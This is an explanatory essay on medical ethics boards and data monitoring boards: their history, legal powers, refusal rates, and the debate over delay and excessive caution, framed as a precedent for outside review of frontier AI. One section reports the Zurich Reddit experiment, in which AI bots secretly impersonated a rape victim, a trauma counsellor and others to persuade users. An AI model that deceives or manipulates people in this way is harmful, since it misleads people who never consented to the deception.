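# Data safety monitoring boards and ethics review boards as independent checks on research, and as a model for reviewing frontier AI

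## What are ethics boards and monitoring boards, and why were they created?

Two kinds of committee oversee medical research on people. An ethics board must approve a study before it begins, and researchers may not lawfully override its refusal. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee in Britain. A monitoring board, also called a data safety monitoring board (DSMB) or data monitoring committee (DMC), is a group of outside experts who review a trial's results while the trial is still running. It only gives advice, which can include stopping the trial. Both kinds of board took shape in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s. They are an obvious precedent for outside review of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

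Monitoring boards mostly watch randomised trials, the standard way of finding out whether a treatment works. Researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment group, which gets the new drug, or a control group, which gets the existing treatment or a placebo (a dummy pill). Random assignment should make the groups similar at the start, so if one group later has far fewer deaths, the drug is the likely reason. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment, so their hopes cannot bias the diagnoses. The doctors who enrol and treat the patients are called investigators. The sponsor is the company, agency or institution that takes responsibility for the trial and usually pays for it.

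Results start to arrive long before a trial ends. An analysis done before the end is called an interim analysis, and results shown separately for each group are called unblinded data. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance for sponsors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats figures as unblinded even if the groups are labeled only A and B. Such figures can still show that patients in one group are dying faster than those in the other.

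### One trial from proposal to finish

Suppose a company wants to test whether its new heart failure pill prolongs life. It plans to enrol 4,000 patients at 80 hospitals and follow them for three years. It writes a protocol, the plan that sets who may join, what dose they get and which outcome will be used to judge the pill.

In the US, the protocol goes to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. The agency can impose a clinical hold, which prevents a drug trial from starting or pauses one already under way. The protocol also goes to an ethics board, along with the patient consent form. The board must judge whether the researchers have minimized the risks, and whether those risks are reasonable given the potential benefits to patients and medical knowledge. It can ask for changes, such as a plainer account of side effects. For a trial this dangerous, the FDA also wants the ethics board to ask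 whether a monitoring board exists and who sits on it. No patient may join until the ethics board has approved the trial.

The company meanwhile appoints the monitoring board, made up of some cardiologists, a biostatistician and perhaps an ethicist. None of them should have another role in the trial or any continuing financial tie to the company apart from the fee for serving. They work under a charter, which sets out in writing when they meet, what data they see and what they may recommend. Everyone should agree on the charter before the first interim analysis, because people who have already seen the results could change the rules to fit them. The trial's plan for interim analyses usually includes a stopping boundary, a threshold that an interim result must cross before the board considers stopping the trial.

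Once enrolment begins, boards for long trials typically meet every six to twelve months, according to *Monitoring Committees*, the opening chapter by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman in a casebook on trial monitoring. A meeting starts with an open session, in which the company and the investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork. They then leave, and in the closed session the members and the statistician who prepared the figures look at the deaths in each group. The members may recommend continuing the trial, changing it (for example, by excluding a type of patient whom the drug seems to harm) or stopping it. They might advise stopping because the drug plainly works, because it plainly does harm, or for futility, which means the trial is very unlikely to show a benefit if it continues. A board need not wait for a scheduled analysis to recommend stopping. In a real trial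 of body cooling after cardiac arrest, *Influence of Cooling duration on Efficacy in Cardiac Arrest Patients (ICECAP)*, the board meets at least once a year but may recommend stopping at any time.

The ethics board also reviews the trial at least once a year, but it generally sees only pooled figures. If 200 of the 4,000 patients have died, it cannot tell whether the deaths split evenly between the groups or 140 to 60. It therefore depends on the investigators or the company to report significant developments, including anything the monitoring board has recommended. The FDA receives reports of serious and unexpected reactions throughout the trial and can order a clinical hold at any point. When the trial is over, the company analyses the full results and submits them to the FDA, which decides whether the company may sell the pill.

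Many trials run without a monitoring board. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) recommended one for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness, but not for most clinical studies, and generally not for early-stage trials or trials of symptom relief. FDA regulations require a monitoring board only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. An ethics board may not approve such a trial unless the sponsor has set up an independent monitoring board.

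### How ethics boards arose

In August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment listed ten conditions for permissible experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first was the subject's voluntary consent. The Code made experimenters responsible for checking consent and did not provide for review by a committee. Many American doctors thought it was about Nazis and did not apply to them.

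Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, made that view hard to hold. "Ethics and Clinical Research" (1966) described 22 studies, many from leading hospitals and universities, in which researchers had endangered patients, often without telling them. In one study, doctors injected live cancer cells into elderly hospital patients. In another, researchers infected children with hepatitis in an institution for the mentally disabled. Yet Beecher had little faith in committees and thought a conscientious investigator was a more reliable safeguard.

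The US Public Health Service took the opposite view. In February 1966, four months before Beecher's paper appeared, the surgeon general announced that the service would fund research on people only after a committee of the investigator's colleagues had reviewed the investigator's judgment about consent, risk and the subjects' rights.

The Public Health Service itself had been running a study around Tuskegee, Alabama, since 1932 to observe the course of untreated syphilis. Its doctors followed about 400 Black men with the disease and 200 without. They told the men they were getting treatment for "bad blood" and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. The 1966 policy did not end the study. In 1969, a panel convened by the government considered objections to the study and advised continuing it. The study stopped only after Jean Heller of the Associated Press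 exposed it in July 1972.

Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. It required institutions that wanted federal health research money to have ethics boards, and it created a national commission to work out the principles behind them. The commission's 1979 Belmont Report named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In practice, these mean getting informed consent, weighing risks against benefits, and choosing subjects fairly, so that the burden does not fall on whoever is poorest or easiest to recruit. In 1991 more than a dozen federal departments and agencies adopted one set of regulations, the Common Rule, for the research they conduct or fund. The FDA has parallel rules for drug and device trials, whoever funds them, so the imaginary heart-failure company needs an ethics board's approval even if it takes no public money.

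### How monitoring boards arose

Approving a trial before it starts does little to protect participants if the treatment later turns out to be killing them, so somebody has to review the results as they come in. In early randomised trials, the investigators, the funder or a steering committee appointed by the funder usually did this, according to *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg, 2012). They had no accepted numerical criteria for stopping a trial, and the emerging results often became widely known.

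The Coronary Drug Project tested five drug regimens against placebo in 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. The US National Heart Institute paid for the trial, which ran at 53 clinical centres. Paul Canner describes it in a chapter that follows DeMets, Furberg and Friedman's *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*. For the first two years, the organisers presented the deaths, illnesses and side effects in each treatment group to all the investigators at their half-yearly meetings. In 1967 they replaced the names of the treatments with the letters A to F.

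On 31 October 1967, the physician Thomas Chalmers wrote to the chairman of the project's Policy Board, a panel of five outside experts, to object to showing investigators the results by treatment. He worried that investigators who saw one drug doing slightly better, possibly by chance, could quit the trial to give their patients that drug. Those who had heard of a side effect might also start diagnosing it too readily. In 1968 the project stopped showing investigators these results and set up a committee to review them.

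The Heart Institute had meanwhile asked a task force under Bernard Greenberg how to organise such large trials. The Greenberg Report of May 1967 said it was "almost essential" to have a board of senior scientists who contributed no data to the trial, and recommended a mechanism for ending a trial early. The FDA explained the reasoning nearly forty years later: someone must watch the interim results to protect the patients, but people closely involved in designing and running a trial may not be able to judge those results objectively.

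The report itself was perhaps less tidy than that account. Fisher, Roecker and DeMets (2001) note in *The Role of an Independent Statistical Analysis Center* that the report did not specify the policy board's functions in detail. The passages that DeMets and colleagues reproduce give three examples of when to stop a trial early: it has answered its question sooner than expected, it cannot reach its aims, or scientific advances have made it unnecessary to continue. They do not list harm to patients. The modern monitoring board seems to come as much from Chalmers's letter and the practice that followed as from the report's text.

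The project's new committee was not independent by present standards. Its 13 to 16 members included the chairman of the trial's steering committee and staff of its coordinating centre. It made recommendations to the Policy Board, which could overturn them. The board did so in May 1970, when men on high-dose oestrogen were having more heart attacks than men on placebo. The committee had voted 10 to 1 to stop the drug in higher-risk patients, but 7 to 5 against stopping it in lower-risk patients. In the lower-risk group, slightly fewer men had died on oestrogen than on placebo (5.1% against 6.1%). The next day, the Policy Board ended the treatment for everyone. According to Canner, an important consideration was that 6.7% of the lower-risk men on oestrogen had suffered a non-fatal heart attack, against 2.9% on placebo. The trial later dropped two more of its five regimens early.

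An AIDS trial from the 1990s illustrates why Chalmers was right to worry about early trends. *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (Ellenberg, Fleming and DeMets, 2019) describes the trial, which compared two drugs, ddI and ddC, in 467 patients. At the first interim analysis, in August 1991, 19 patients on ddI had got worse or died, against 39 on ddC. The monitoring board kept the figures to itself and recommended continuing. The gap then closed from one meeting to the next. The final counts were 157 on ddI and 152 on ddC, with slightly more deaths on ddI. If doctors and patients had seen the first figures, the trial would very probably have collapsed, and they would have wrongly believed that ddI was better.

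After the Greenberg Report, essentially every large multi-centre trial funded by the Heart Institute had a separate committee to review its results, and other government funders developed similar systems. Drug companies began using such committees later, mostly from the 1990s. Fisher and colleagues observe that funding for large American trials had shifted from government towards industry over three decades, which partly explains the change. The FDA adds that companies were running more trials with death or serious illness as the outcome, often jointly with government agencies that required a monitoring board. Scientists had also become more alert to biased results, and ethics boards were asking who was watching over patients in trials spread across many hospitals.

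Companies wanted to keep control of their data, which they would have to submit to regulators in a set form. Fisher and colleagues describe an arrangement that lets the company or its contractor collect the data without knowing who got which treatment, while an outside statistical centre holds the treatment codes and prepares the board's reports.

Their own centre did this for a trial of a haemoglobin solution in severely injured patients, the first large company-sponsored trial under the FDA's rule for emergency research without consent. Before the first planned interim analysis, the statisticians, who were from outside the company, noticed more deaths among patients receiving the solution and alerted the board. The board asked for more data, and within 72 hours the company had contacted every hospital and new figures were ready for analysis. Enrolment stopped 24 days later. The company's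 money and staff made that speed possible.

The surgeon general's 1966 policy and the FDA's explanation of the Greenberg Report rest on much the same idea, that even honest investigators and sponsors can misjudge their own trial. They have put years or a great deal of money into it, and they stand to gain if it goes on. So an ethics board decides whether the trial may begin, and a monitoring board sees the results first and advises whether it should continue. These boards have not been fully independent, however. The first ethics boards under the 1966 policy were committees of the investigator's own colleagues, and the sponsor or the trial's steering committee still usually picks the monitoring board.

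## What can an ethics board block, and how often does it refuse?

In the United States, an ethics board can block most federally funded research on people and trials of new drugs and medical devices, and no hospital director, university president or company executive can overrule it. But boards rarely refuse. In two national surveys, from the 1970s and 1980s, they turned down fewer than one proposal in a hundred and far more often sent proposals back for changes.

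### Which studies need approval

The Common Rule applies to research on human subjects. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalizable knowledge, and a human subject as a living person with whom the researchers interact or whose identifiable private information they use. A surgeon who tries a new operation purely to help one patient is not doing research under this definition and does not need a board's approval, however risky the operation. Setting out to compare the new operation with the old one and publish the results would count as research.

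The Common Rule exempts eight categories of research, which include comparisons of ordinary teaching methods and many anonymous surveys. A few of these categories still require a limited check on how the researchers will protect people's data.

Expedited review is for studies that pose no more than minimal risk and are of a type on a government list, such as those that take small blood samples from healthy adults. Minimal risk means no more risk than people meet in daily life or in a routine medical examination. The chair or an experienced member can approve such a study or demand changes without a meeting, but only the full board can refuse it.

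Everything else, including the heart failure trial imagined earlier, goes to a meeting of the full board. A board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. More than half of the members must attend, including a non-scientist. Approval requires votes from a majority of those present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. On a board of 14, at least eight members must attend, and if only eight do, five must vote in favour. Members with a conflict of interest may answer questions but cannot take part in the decision.

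The board may approve a study only if it meets every criterion in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020). The researchers must minimize risks by using a sound design and, where they can, procedures that the patients would undergo anyway. In the heart failure trial, they might take blood samples when the patients' doctors are drawing blood for treatment. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. The researchers must also choose subjects fairly, obtain and document informed consent, and protect privacy. Where appropriate, they must monitor the data for signs of harm. Children, prisoners and other vulnerable people need extra safeguards.

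The regulations give no formula for deciding whether a risk is reasonable, so two boards can disagree about the same trial. They do specify that a board should consider only the risks and benefits of the research itself. The Social Security Administration's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* contains the same restriction. In a trial with heart patients, for example, the board should not count the risk of dying that the patients would face under ordinary care. It also should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from the research. If researchers want to test a drug that sharpens soldiers' attention, the board can consider side effects in the volunteers, but not what armies might later do with the drug.

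### Why officials cannot overturn a refusal

Officials at the institution may cancel a study that the board has approved, for example because they think it is too expensive, but they may not approve one that the board has not, even if they are convinced it would save lives. This rule is section 46.112 of the regulations of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which has restated it in letters to institutions it investigated. The FDA's version, *Review by institution* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), is almost identical and was in force in June 2026.

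A board that refuses a study must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to reply, but the federal rules provide no appeal to a higher body. In a 1970s survey that the National Academies Press summarises, half of the boards had some provision for appeals. The head of a federal department can waive the Common Rule for particular research if the alternative procedures are consistent with the Belmont Report. A company can also take a refused trial to another board. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors tell each new board about earlier reviews, but dropped the idea in 2006.

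A board can also suspend or end a study it has already approved if the researchers break its conditions or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm (Section 46.113). In *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491*, a study for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Bell, Whiton and Connelly (1998) surveyed more than 2,000 researchers, board members and officials, mostly about events in 1995. Thirty-seven percent of chairs said their board had suspended or ended at least one approval in the past year. Of those chairs, 48% cited a researcher's failure to obtain approval to continue, and 19% cited harm to a subject. So only about 7% of all boards had used the power in response to harm. This low figure is perhaps unsurprising, since boards generally see only pooled results.

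An ethics board can't block a study that researchers never submit. In the same survey, a third of chairs knew of at least one study in the past year that had started without approval. Asked why this happens, 53% of chairs blamed ignorance of the rules, and 46% said the investigators had not thought of their work as research. HHS can withdraw an institution's permission to do federally funded research on people, and the institution may then lose its grants. HHS lists Boston University Medical Center in 2013 and Bloomsburg University of Pennsylvania in 2020 among the institutions where studies started without approval.

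Federal law generally does not require an ethics board to approve experiments that a private company runs on people with its own money, unless they involve a product that the FDA regulates. Facebook, for example, altered what thousands of its users saw in their news feeds to find out whether their friends' happy or gloomy posts affected their mood. The journal that published the results in 2014 noted that Facebook, as a private company, had been under no obligation to follow the Common Rule. A few states, such as Maryland, have their own laws requiring review of such experiments.

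### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, it is a crime to start a clinical trial of a medicine without the approval of a research ethics committee. If the committee refuses, the applicant can revise the study and apply again, or appeal and have a different committee consider it. National Health Service policy requires approval for much other research in the service, and a hospital will not let a study begin without it. University research outside the health service usually goes to the university's own committee, whose authority comes from the university's rules.

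The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 lets each country organise its own ethics committees. If a committee gives a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country under national law, the government must refuse the trial there and provide a way to appeal. The refusal does not stop the trial in other member states.

A right of appeal makes a refusal less final without necessarily weakening the veto. In Britain, an ethics committee still decides, and the sponsor cannot overrule it.

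### How often boards refuse

American boards rarely rejected proposals in the earlier counts collected by Bell and colleagues. A University of Michigan survey for the commission that wrote the Belmont Report covered a year ending in 1975. Boards rejected about 20 of 2,500 proposals, or 0.8%, while 55% of proposals underwent changes. In a 1982 survey of 341 chairs, the average board considered 133 proposals a year, returned 52 for changes and rejected one, while two were withdrawn. Several later studies also found very few rejections.

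In Bell and colleagues' survey, 43% of researchers had changed their study in response to the board. The figure was 49% for studies that went to the full board and 24% for those given expedited review. A third of boards had not approved any proposal as submitted.

All of these figures are decades old. Even a new refusal rate would understate how often boards turn down riskier studies if it were calculated over all submissions, because it would include exempt and expedited reviews. These made up 42% of first reviews by 1995, and expedited reviewers cannot refuse a study on their own.

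A board's veto can be strong even if the board rarely refuses a study. Suppose a board tells a researcher to drop a spinal tap that would not benefit the patients. Whether the researcher complies or gives up the study, the board records no refusal. Boards can also defer a decision until they get the changes they want. In the 1982 survey, researchers withdrew twice as many proposals as boards rejected, although some may have withdrawn for other reasons, such as losing their funding.

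The veto may have most of its effect before researchers apply, because someone who knows that a board will not accept a study is unlikely to spend weeks writing it up. Bell and colleagues asked researchers what had a high impact on the protection of subjects at their institution. Fear of legal liability was named by 67%, precautions that researchers took while planning their studies by 64%, general awareness created by the regulations by 63%, and the board's actions by 58%. These are researchers' opinions of their own conduct, so they are weak evidence, but they are consistent with much of the effect coming before the review.

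Low refusal rates may also mean that boards are too lenient or too rushed. In 1995, the busiest tenth of boards spent an average of three minutes of meeting time on each new study that went to the full board, while the least busy tenth spent 21 minutes. Even counting the hours that members and staff spent preparing before meetings, the busiest boards spent about half as much time on each new study as the least busy ones.

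The changes that boards demanded were often modest too. Among researchers who had to change something, 78% changed the consent form and only 6% changed the scientific design. Of all the researchers surveyed, 60% thought the review had made no difference to the protection of their subjects, and 39% thought it had strengthened that protection. A 1992 study that Bell and colleagues cite found that review never made a consent form easier to read by more than one school grade. Most of the forms remained too hard for most potential subjects to read.

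A refusal rate below 1% could come from a board that researchers take very seriously or from one that would approve almost anything. The counts are not enough to tell which, because they do not include how many dangerous studies boards approved, how many good ones they refused, or how many studies researchers never proposed. Independent experts could find out more by reviewing a sample of approved and refused proposals without knowing what the board had decided.

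### A committee that could only advise

In a recent Swiss case, the ethics committee had no veto. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments there to test how persuasive they were. According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), they started 34 accounts, but posts from 21 of them were soon hidden from other users. The other 13 stayed active, and the bots posted about 1,700 comments in all.

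Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers also used a second AI model to guess users' age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their old posts. They falsely told that model that the users had given informed consent.

The faculty's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The experiment ignored the recommendation about rules, since the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. A university spokesperson said the committee's recommendations were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal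 Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers maintained that the committee had approved the study.

The committee's lack of power was by design. Swiss law requires a cantonal (regional) ethics board to approve research into human disease or the structure and function of the body. Studies that record only behaviour usually fall outside this law, according to the University of Zurich's guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025). The faculty committee reviews such studies if the researchers apply. It gives a positive, conditionally positive or negative opinion under its rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020).

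Other Swiss universities are stricter. The University of Lucerne requires prior review even for research that national law doesn't cover if it involves physical intervention or psychological stress, according to the university's *Ethics Board* page.

The forum's moderators complained to the University of Zurich after the researchers told them about the experiment. By the moderators' account, the university replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher but had no power to block publication. It added that the study had yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal. The researchers dropped their plans to publish only after a public outcry, while Reddit was preparing legal demands. The university promised stricter review and said the committee would consult online communities before such experiments in future. But the university's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von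 Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), a self-assessment form, still lets researchers decide whether they need to apply.

A binding veto would probably have stopped this version of the study, because the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that an ethics committee should have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission, tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. If an American university had run the study with federal funding, its board could have made these conditions of approval.

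Even so, a veto might not have been enough. Hurst admitted that a reviewer might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. The moderators said the researchers switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university says the lead researcher left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. If that is right, a binding refusal might not have applied, because the university no longer employed the person running the study.

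## Are ethics boards too slow and too cautious?

The committee in Zurich had doubts about a study but no power to stop it. Many American researchers complain that their boards, which do have a veto, hold up harmless or even life-saving studies for months.

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, made the most sweeping case against ethics boards in *The Censor's Hand* (2015). In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, he called the ethics review system "virtually a model of how to regulate badly". He argued that boards answer to almost nobody and regulate more details of more studies than they can responsibly review, while good regulators are accountable and have manageable workloads. The health lawyer George Annas, in *Research Censorship on Campus*, found the argument "simultaneously over-the-top and compelling". The economist Chris Blattman teaches his students to keep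 their board happy because their careers can depend on it. He agreed with many of Schneider's points, but thought Schneider went much too far in denying there was good evidence that boards protect anyone.

Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer in Texas, argues in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that ethics review blocks medical advances and that people die as a result. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, began his review of the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten with a 2009 study by Rob Knight. Knight swabbed one person's skin or mouth and then another's to see how many bacteria moved between them, and compared the risk to that of kissing someone's hand. His board worried that the subjects might get AIDS, and would not listen when he explained that AIDS does not spread by skin contact. Alexander thought that boards might prevent a few deaths but caused tens of thousands.

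In Slate Star Codex's *My IRB Nightmare* (2017), Scott Alexander described trying to check a questionnaire that doctors use to screen for bipolar disorder. He suspected that it flagged people with ordinary changes in mood, such as being happy when their football team won and sad when it lost. He planned to give it to new patients on his psychiatric ward and compare their answers with an experienced colleague's diagnosis. The review board wanted patients to sign the consent form in pen, but the ward did not allow them to have pens. After the board found 27 infractions, he and his colleague shredded the data and gave up. A post on a statistics blog, *Yet another IRB horror story* (2018), quotes this ending and blames a habit of forbidding whatever the rules do not explicitly allow, though it acknowledges that board staff are often helpful and well-meaning. This is one side of a single case,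 and Alexander warned that he had pieced it together from memory years later, but questionnaires are among the safest kinds of research.

### Why a board would err towards caution

A board can approve a study that harms someone, or delay one that would have helped. If a subject dies, the family grieves, and investigators will want to know who approved the study. If a good treatment arrives two months late, the patients who die in those months die of their disease, as others did before, and nobody traces their deaths to the board.

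Occasionally one of these patients speaks up. A man named Seliger, who was dying of cancer, told Undark (2024) that he was frustrated that bureaucratic hurdles could delay the trials he hoped to join. In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026), Joshua Pearce argued that such delays cause far more deaths than ethics review prevents. In a reply to his critics, *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026), he imagined that a board's members had caught the fatal disease whose trials they were holding up, and expected that they would meet more often than once a month and accept more risk.

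Between 1999 and 2001, federal regulators gave boards a stronger reason for caution. In May 1999, the office that then policed ethics boards suspended around 2,000 federally funded studies on people at Duke University Medical Center for several days. The office objected to how Duke's board worked, including its record-keeping and its yearly reviews of ongoing studies. The suspension was not prompted by a subject's death.

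That September, Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He was 18 and had a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, which he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. The trial was testing the safety of a treatment meant for babies with a fatal form of the disorder, so he did not expect it to cure him. Doctors infused a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene, and he died four days later of a massive immune reaction. The FDA found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients and had treated him even though his ammonia level was above the protocol's limit. His consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. The head of the institute running the trial had a financial stake in a gene therapy company.

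Ellen Roche was a healthy 24-year-old who worked at Johns Hopkins University's asthma centre. In May 2001 she inhaled hexamethonium, an old blood pressure drug, for a study of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. Her lungs failed and she died in June. Doctors' reports from the 1950s had linked the drug to lung damage, but neither the researcher nor the ethics board had found them. In July the Office for Human Research Protections, the successor to the office that had suspended Duke, suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. It let research resume within days, under restrictions, but the university had to review many studies again.

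A better search of the literature before approval might have saved Roche. Gelsinger's death had more to do with what the researchers did after approval, and a slower board would probably not have prevented it. But a university's lawyers could look at both cases and at Duke and draw the simpler conclusion that a single failing might cost the institution all its federal money for research on people, while no regulator would punish it for being slow.

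Critics tend to say that the boards' excessive caution was at its worst in these years. The surveys of refusals and changes described earlier mostly cover 1995 or before, so they can't be used to test this claim. In the late 1990s, though, between 25% and 77% of American boards, depending on the type of study, were already reviewing exempt or expedited research more strictly than the regulations required.

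### One study, 43 reviews

Lee Green and colleagues (2006) needed ethics approval to observe how 43 primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs worked. The study gave no patient any treatment, and the researchers sent every site the same plan. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it an expedited review, 31 took it to the full board and one rejected it as too risky. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, some as many as six times. Only 12% wanted any change to the study's procedures or substance, and most of the other requests were about the wording of the consent form. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The research staff spent about 4,680 hours seeking approval, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

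Other studies have been approved more easily. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* followed a project to improve care at 14 hospitals. All 14 approved it without changing the protocol or the consent form, although 13 reviewed it separately.

When boards disagree, the strictest one is not necessarily wrong. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, discusses an international study whose researchers complained that an overzealous committee had hampered their work in New Zealand. He points out that one could equally say only the New Zealand committee had spotted the risks. This argument does little to defend the boards in Green's study, because most of them were correcting wording.

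Boards can also be fussy about some parts of a study and lax about others. Charles Lidz and colleagues observed 20 panels at ten medical institutions review 104 protocols, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. In half of the reviews, nobody compared the risks with the benefits, though federal rules require this comparison for approval. Among reviews of studies that posed more than minimal risk, 21% did not discuss how to reduce it. The panels often criticised study design, but perhaps not very expertly. *Flying Blind* reports that some board members interviewed by researchers felt unqualified to judge scientific merit and others admitted that they ignored it.

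Recent figures for approval times vary widely, partly because they measure different periods. For an international study of critically ill children, *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports a median of 35 days at the participating hospitals. Pearce cites a median of 216 days for a large American study with a central board, but this is counted from the first planning call and includes the weeks or months researchers spent preparing their application. He also cites 784 days for a stroke trial, counted from the first submission to any regulator until a hospital was ready to begin.

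Hunter notes that applications in New South Wales in 2012 spent an average of 77 days in review, including 32 days back with the researchers, who were presumably making changes. *Evaluating the impact of delayed study startup on accrual in cancer studies* lists funding, contracts between companies and hospitals, and slow committees among the common causes of delay to trials. Even within the approval process, much of the work lies outside the ethics committee. For one interview and questionnaire study in England's National Health Service, the researchers recorded 491 exchanges with 89 people involved in ethics and governance approvals.

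Pearce points to a scheme called Real-Time IRB, which cut the time for ethics review from 63 days to 18.8. If a board can do the same job in under three weeks, about six weeks of the original review time were avoidable. Min-Fu Tsan, who defends the present system, argued in his exchange with Pearce that there was no evidence that ethics review delays trials, but the Real-Time IRB result makes that hard to accept.

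Silberman and Kahn's *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* found too little evidence to estimate the total burden, but concluded that review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome for studies at many sites. Running a board is fairly cheap. Jeremy Sugarman's survey of major medical centres, summarised on Bioethics Today, found that the median board cost $741,920 a year, or roughly $400 to $600 per review. If the critics are right, the larger burden falls on researchers and future patients.

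### The checklist and the oxygen trial

Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins, led a project to prevent infections from catheters placed in large veins. More than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, took part. Doctors had to follow a short checklist: wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin if possible and remove catheters that were no longer needed. Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that the median infection rate had fallen from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months.

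Johns Hopkins had decided that the project did not need full ethics review or the patients' consent. After a complaint, the Office for Human Research Protections disagreed in 2007. Data collection stopped, and plans to extend the project to other states stalled. The surgeon Atul Gawande attacked the decision in *The New York Times*, and in February 2008 the office said the work could continue because the hospitals were now only using a proven method. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review without patients' consent.

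The text of the rules supported the office, because Pronovost's team was collecting data systematically to learn something that would apply elsewhere, and that counted as research. The office also did not forbid anyone to wash their hands. But the result was perverse, because a hospital could have required the same checklist for every patient without asking an ethics board, as long as it did not try to learn whether the checklist would work elsewhere.

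The dispute over the SUPPORT trial is harder. From 2005 to 2009, doctors at about two dozen American hospitals randomly assigned 1,316 very premature babies to a blood oxygen saturation target of either 85–89% or 91–95%. Doctors ordinarily aimed for between 85% and 95%. Too much oxygen can blind such babies, and too little can damage their brains or kill them. In the lower-target group, 19.9% died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher-target group. But 8.6% of the survivors in the lower-target group had severe eye disease, compared with 17.9% in the higher-target group.

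In March 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections told the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which had led the trial, that its consent form had not warned parents of the foreseeable risks of blindness, brain damage and death. Leaders of the NIH and more than 40 bioethicists defended the trial, arguing that both targets were within normal care and that nobody had known the lower one would lead to more deaths. Babies in the trial had also been more likely to survive than eligible babies who were not enrolled.

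Another large group of scholars sided with the office, as did the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that the trial changed the babies' care, because each baby was kept at one end of the range by chance rather than by a doctor's judgment. The researchers were counting deaths and eye disease because they thought the target might affect them, so parents should have been told this. They also thought the comparison with babies outside the trial was weak, since the enrolled babies may have been healthier to begin with. In June 2013 the office suspended its action against the university and promised new guidance, but did not withdraw its criticism.

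The hospitals' own boards had all approved SUPPORT, a trial that critics of ethics review often cite. Either those boards were too lax, if the federal office was right, or the regulator above them was too cautious, if it was wrong. Whitney had a different objection to the oversight of research on newborns. According to the bookseller Abbey's page for *From Oversight to Overkill*, he argued in 2012 that ethics review had skewed enrolment in an oxygen study, so that the resulting recommendations suited disadvantaged children less well.

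### Counting the lives lost to delay

Christie and colleagues (2007) made the simplest estimate of deaths from slow ethics review. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1% a year, or 360 people. Ethics review of one cancer trial had taken about two months. They reasoned that if all progress came two months later, about 60 people a year would die who would otherwise have lived. This assumes that the whole improvement came from research delayed by such reviews, though some of it surely came from earlier diagnosis, less smoking or trials in other countries.

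Whitney and Schneider (2011) developed a fuller method and applied it to ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in about 17,200 heart attack patients from 16 countries. Together, the two drugs reduced deaths from heart attacks and related causes by 42% over five weeks. British doctors only had to mention to patients that they would be taking part in research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word consent form. Britain enrolled about 6,000 patients, and the United States only 400.

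Whitney and Schneider multiplied four numbers:

Lives lost = eligible patients per month × fall in the death rate × months of delay × rise in use of the treatment

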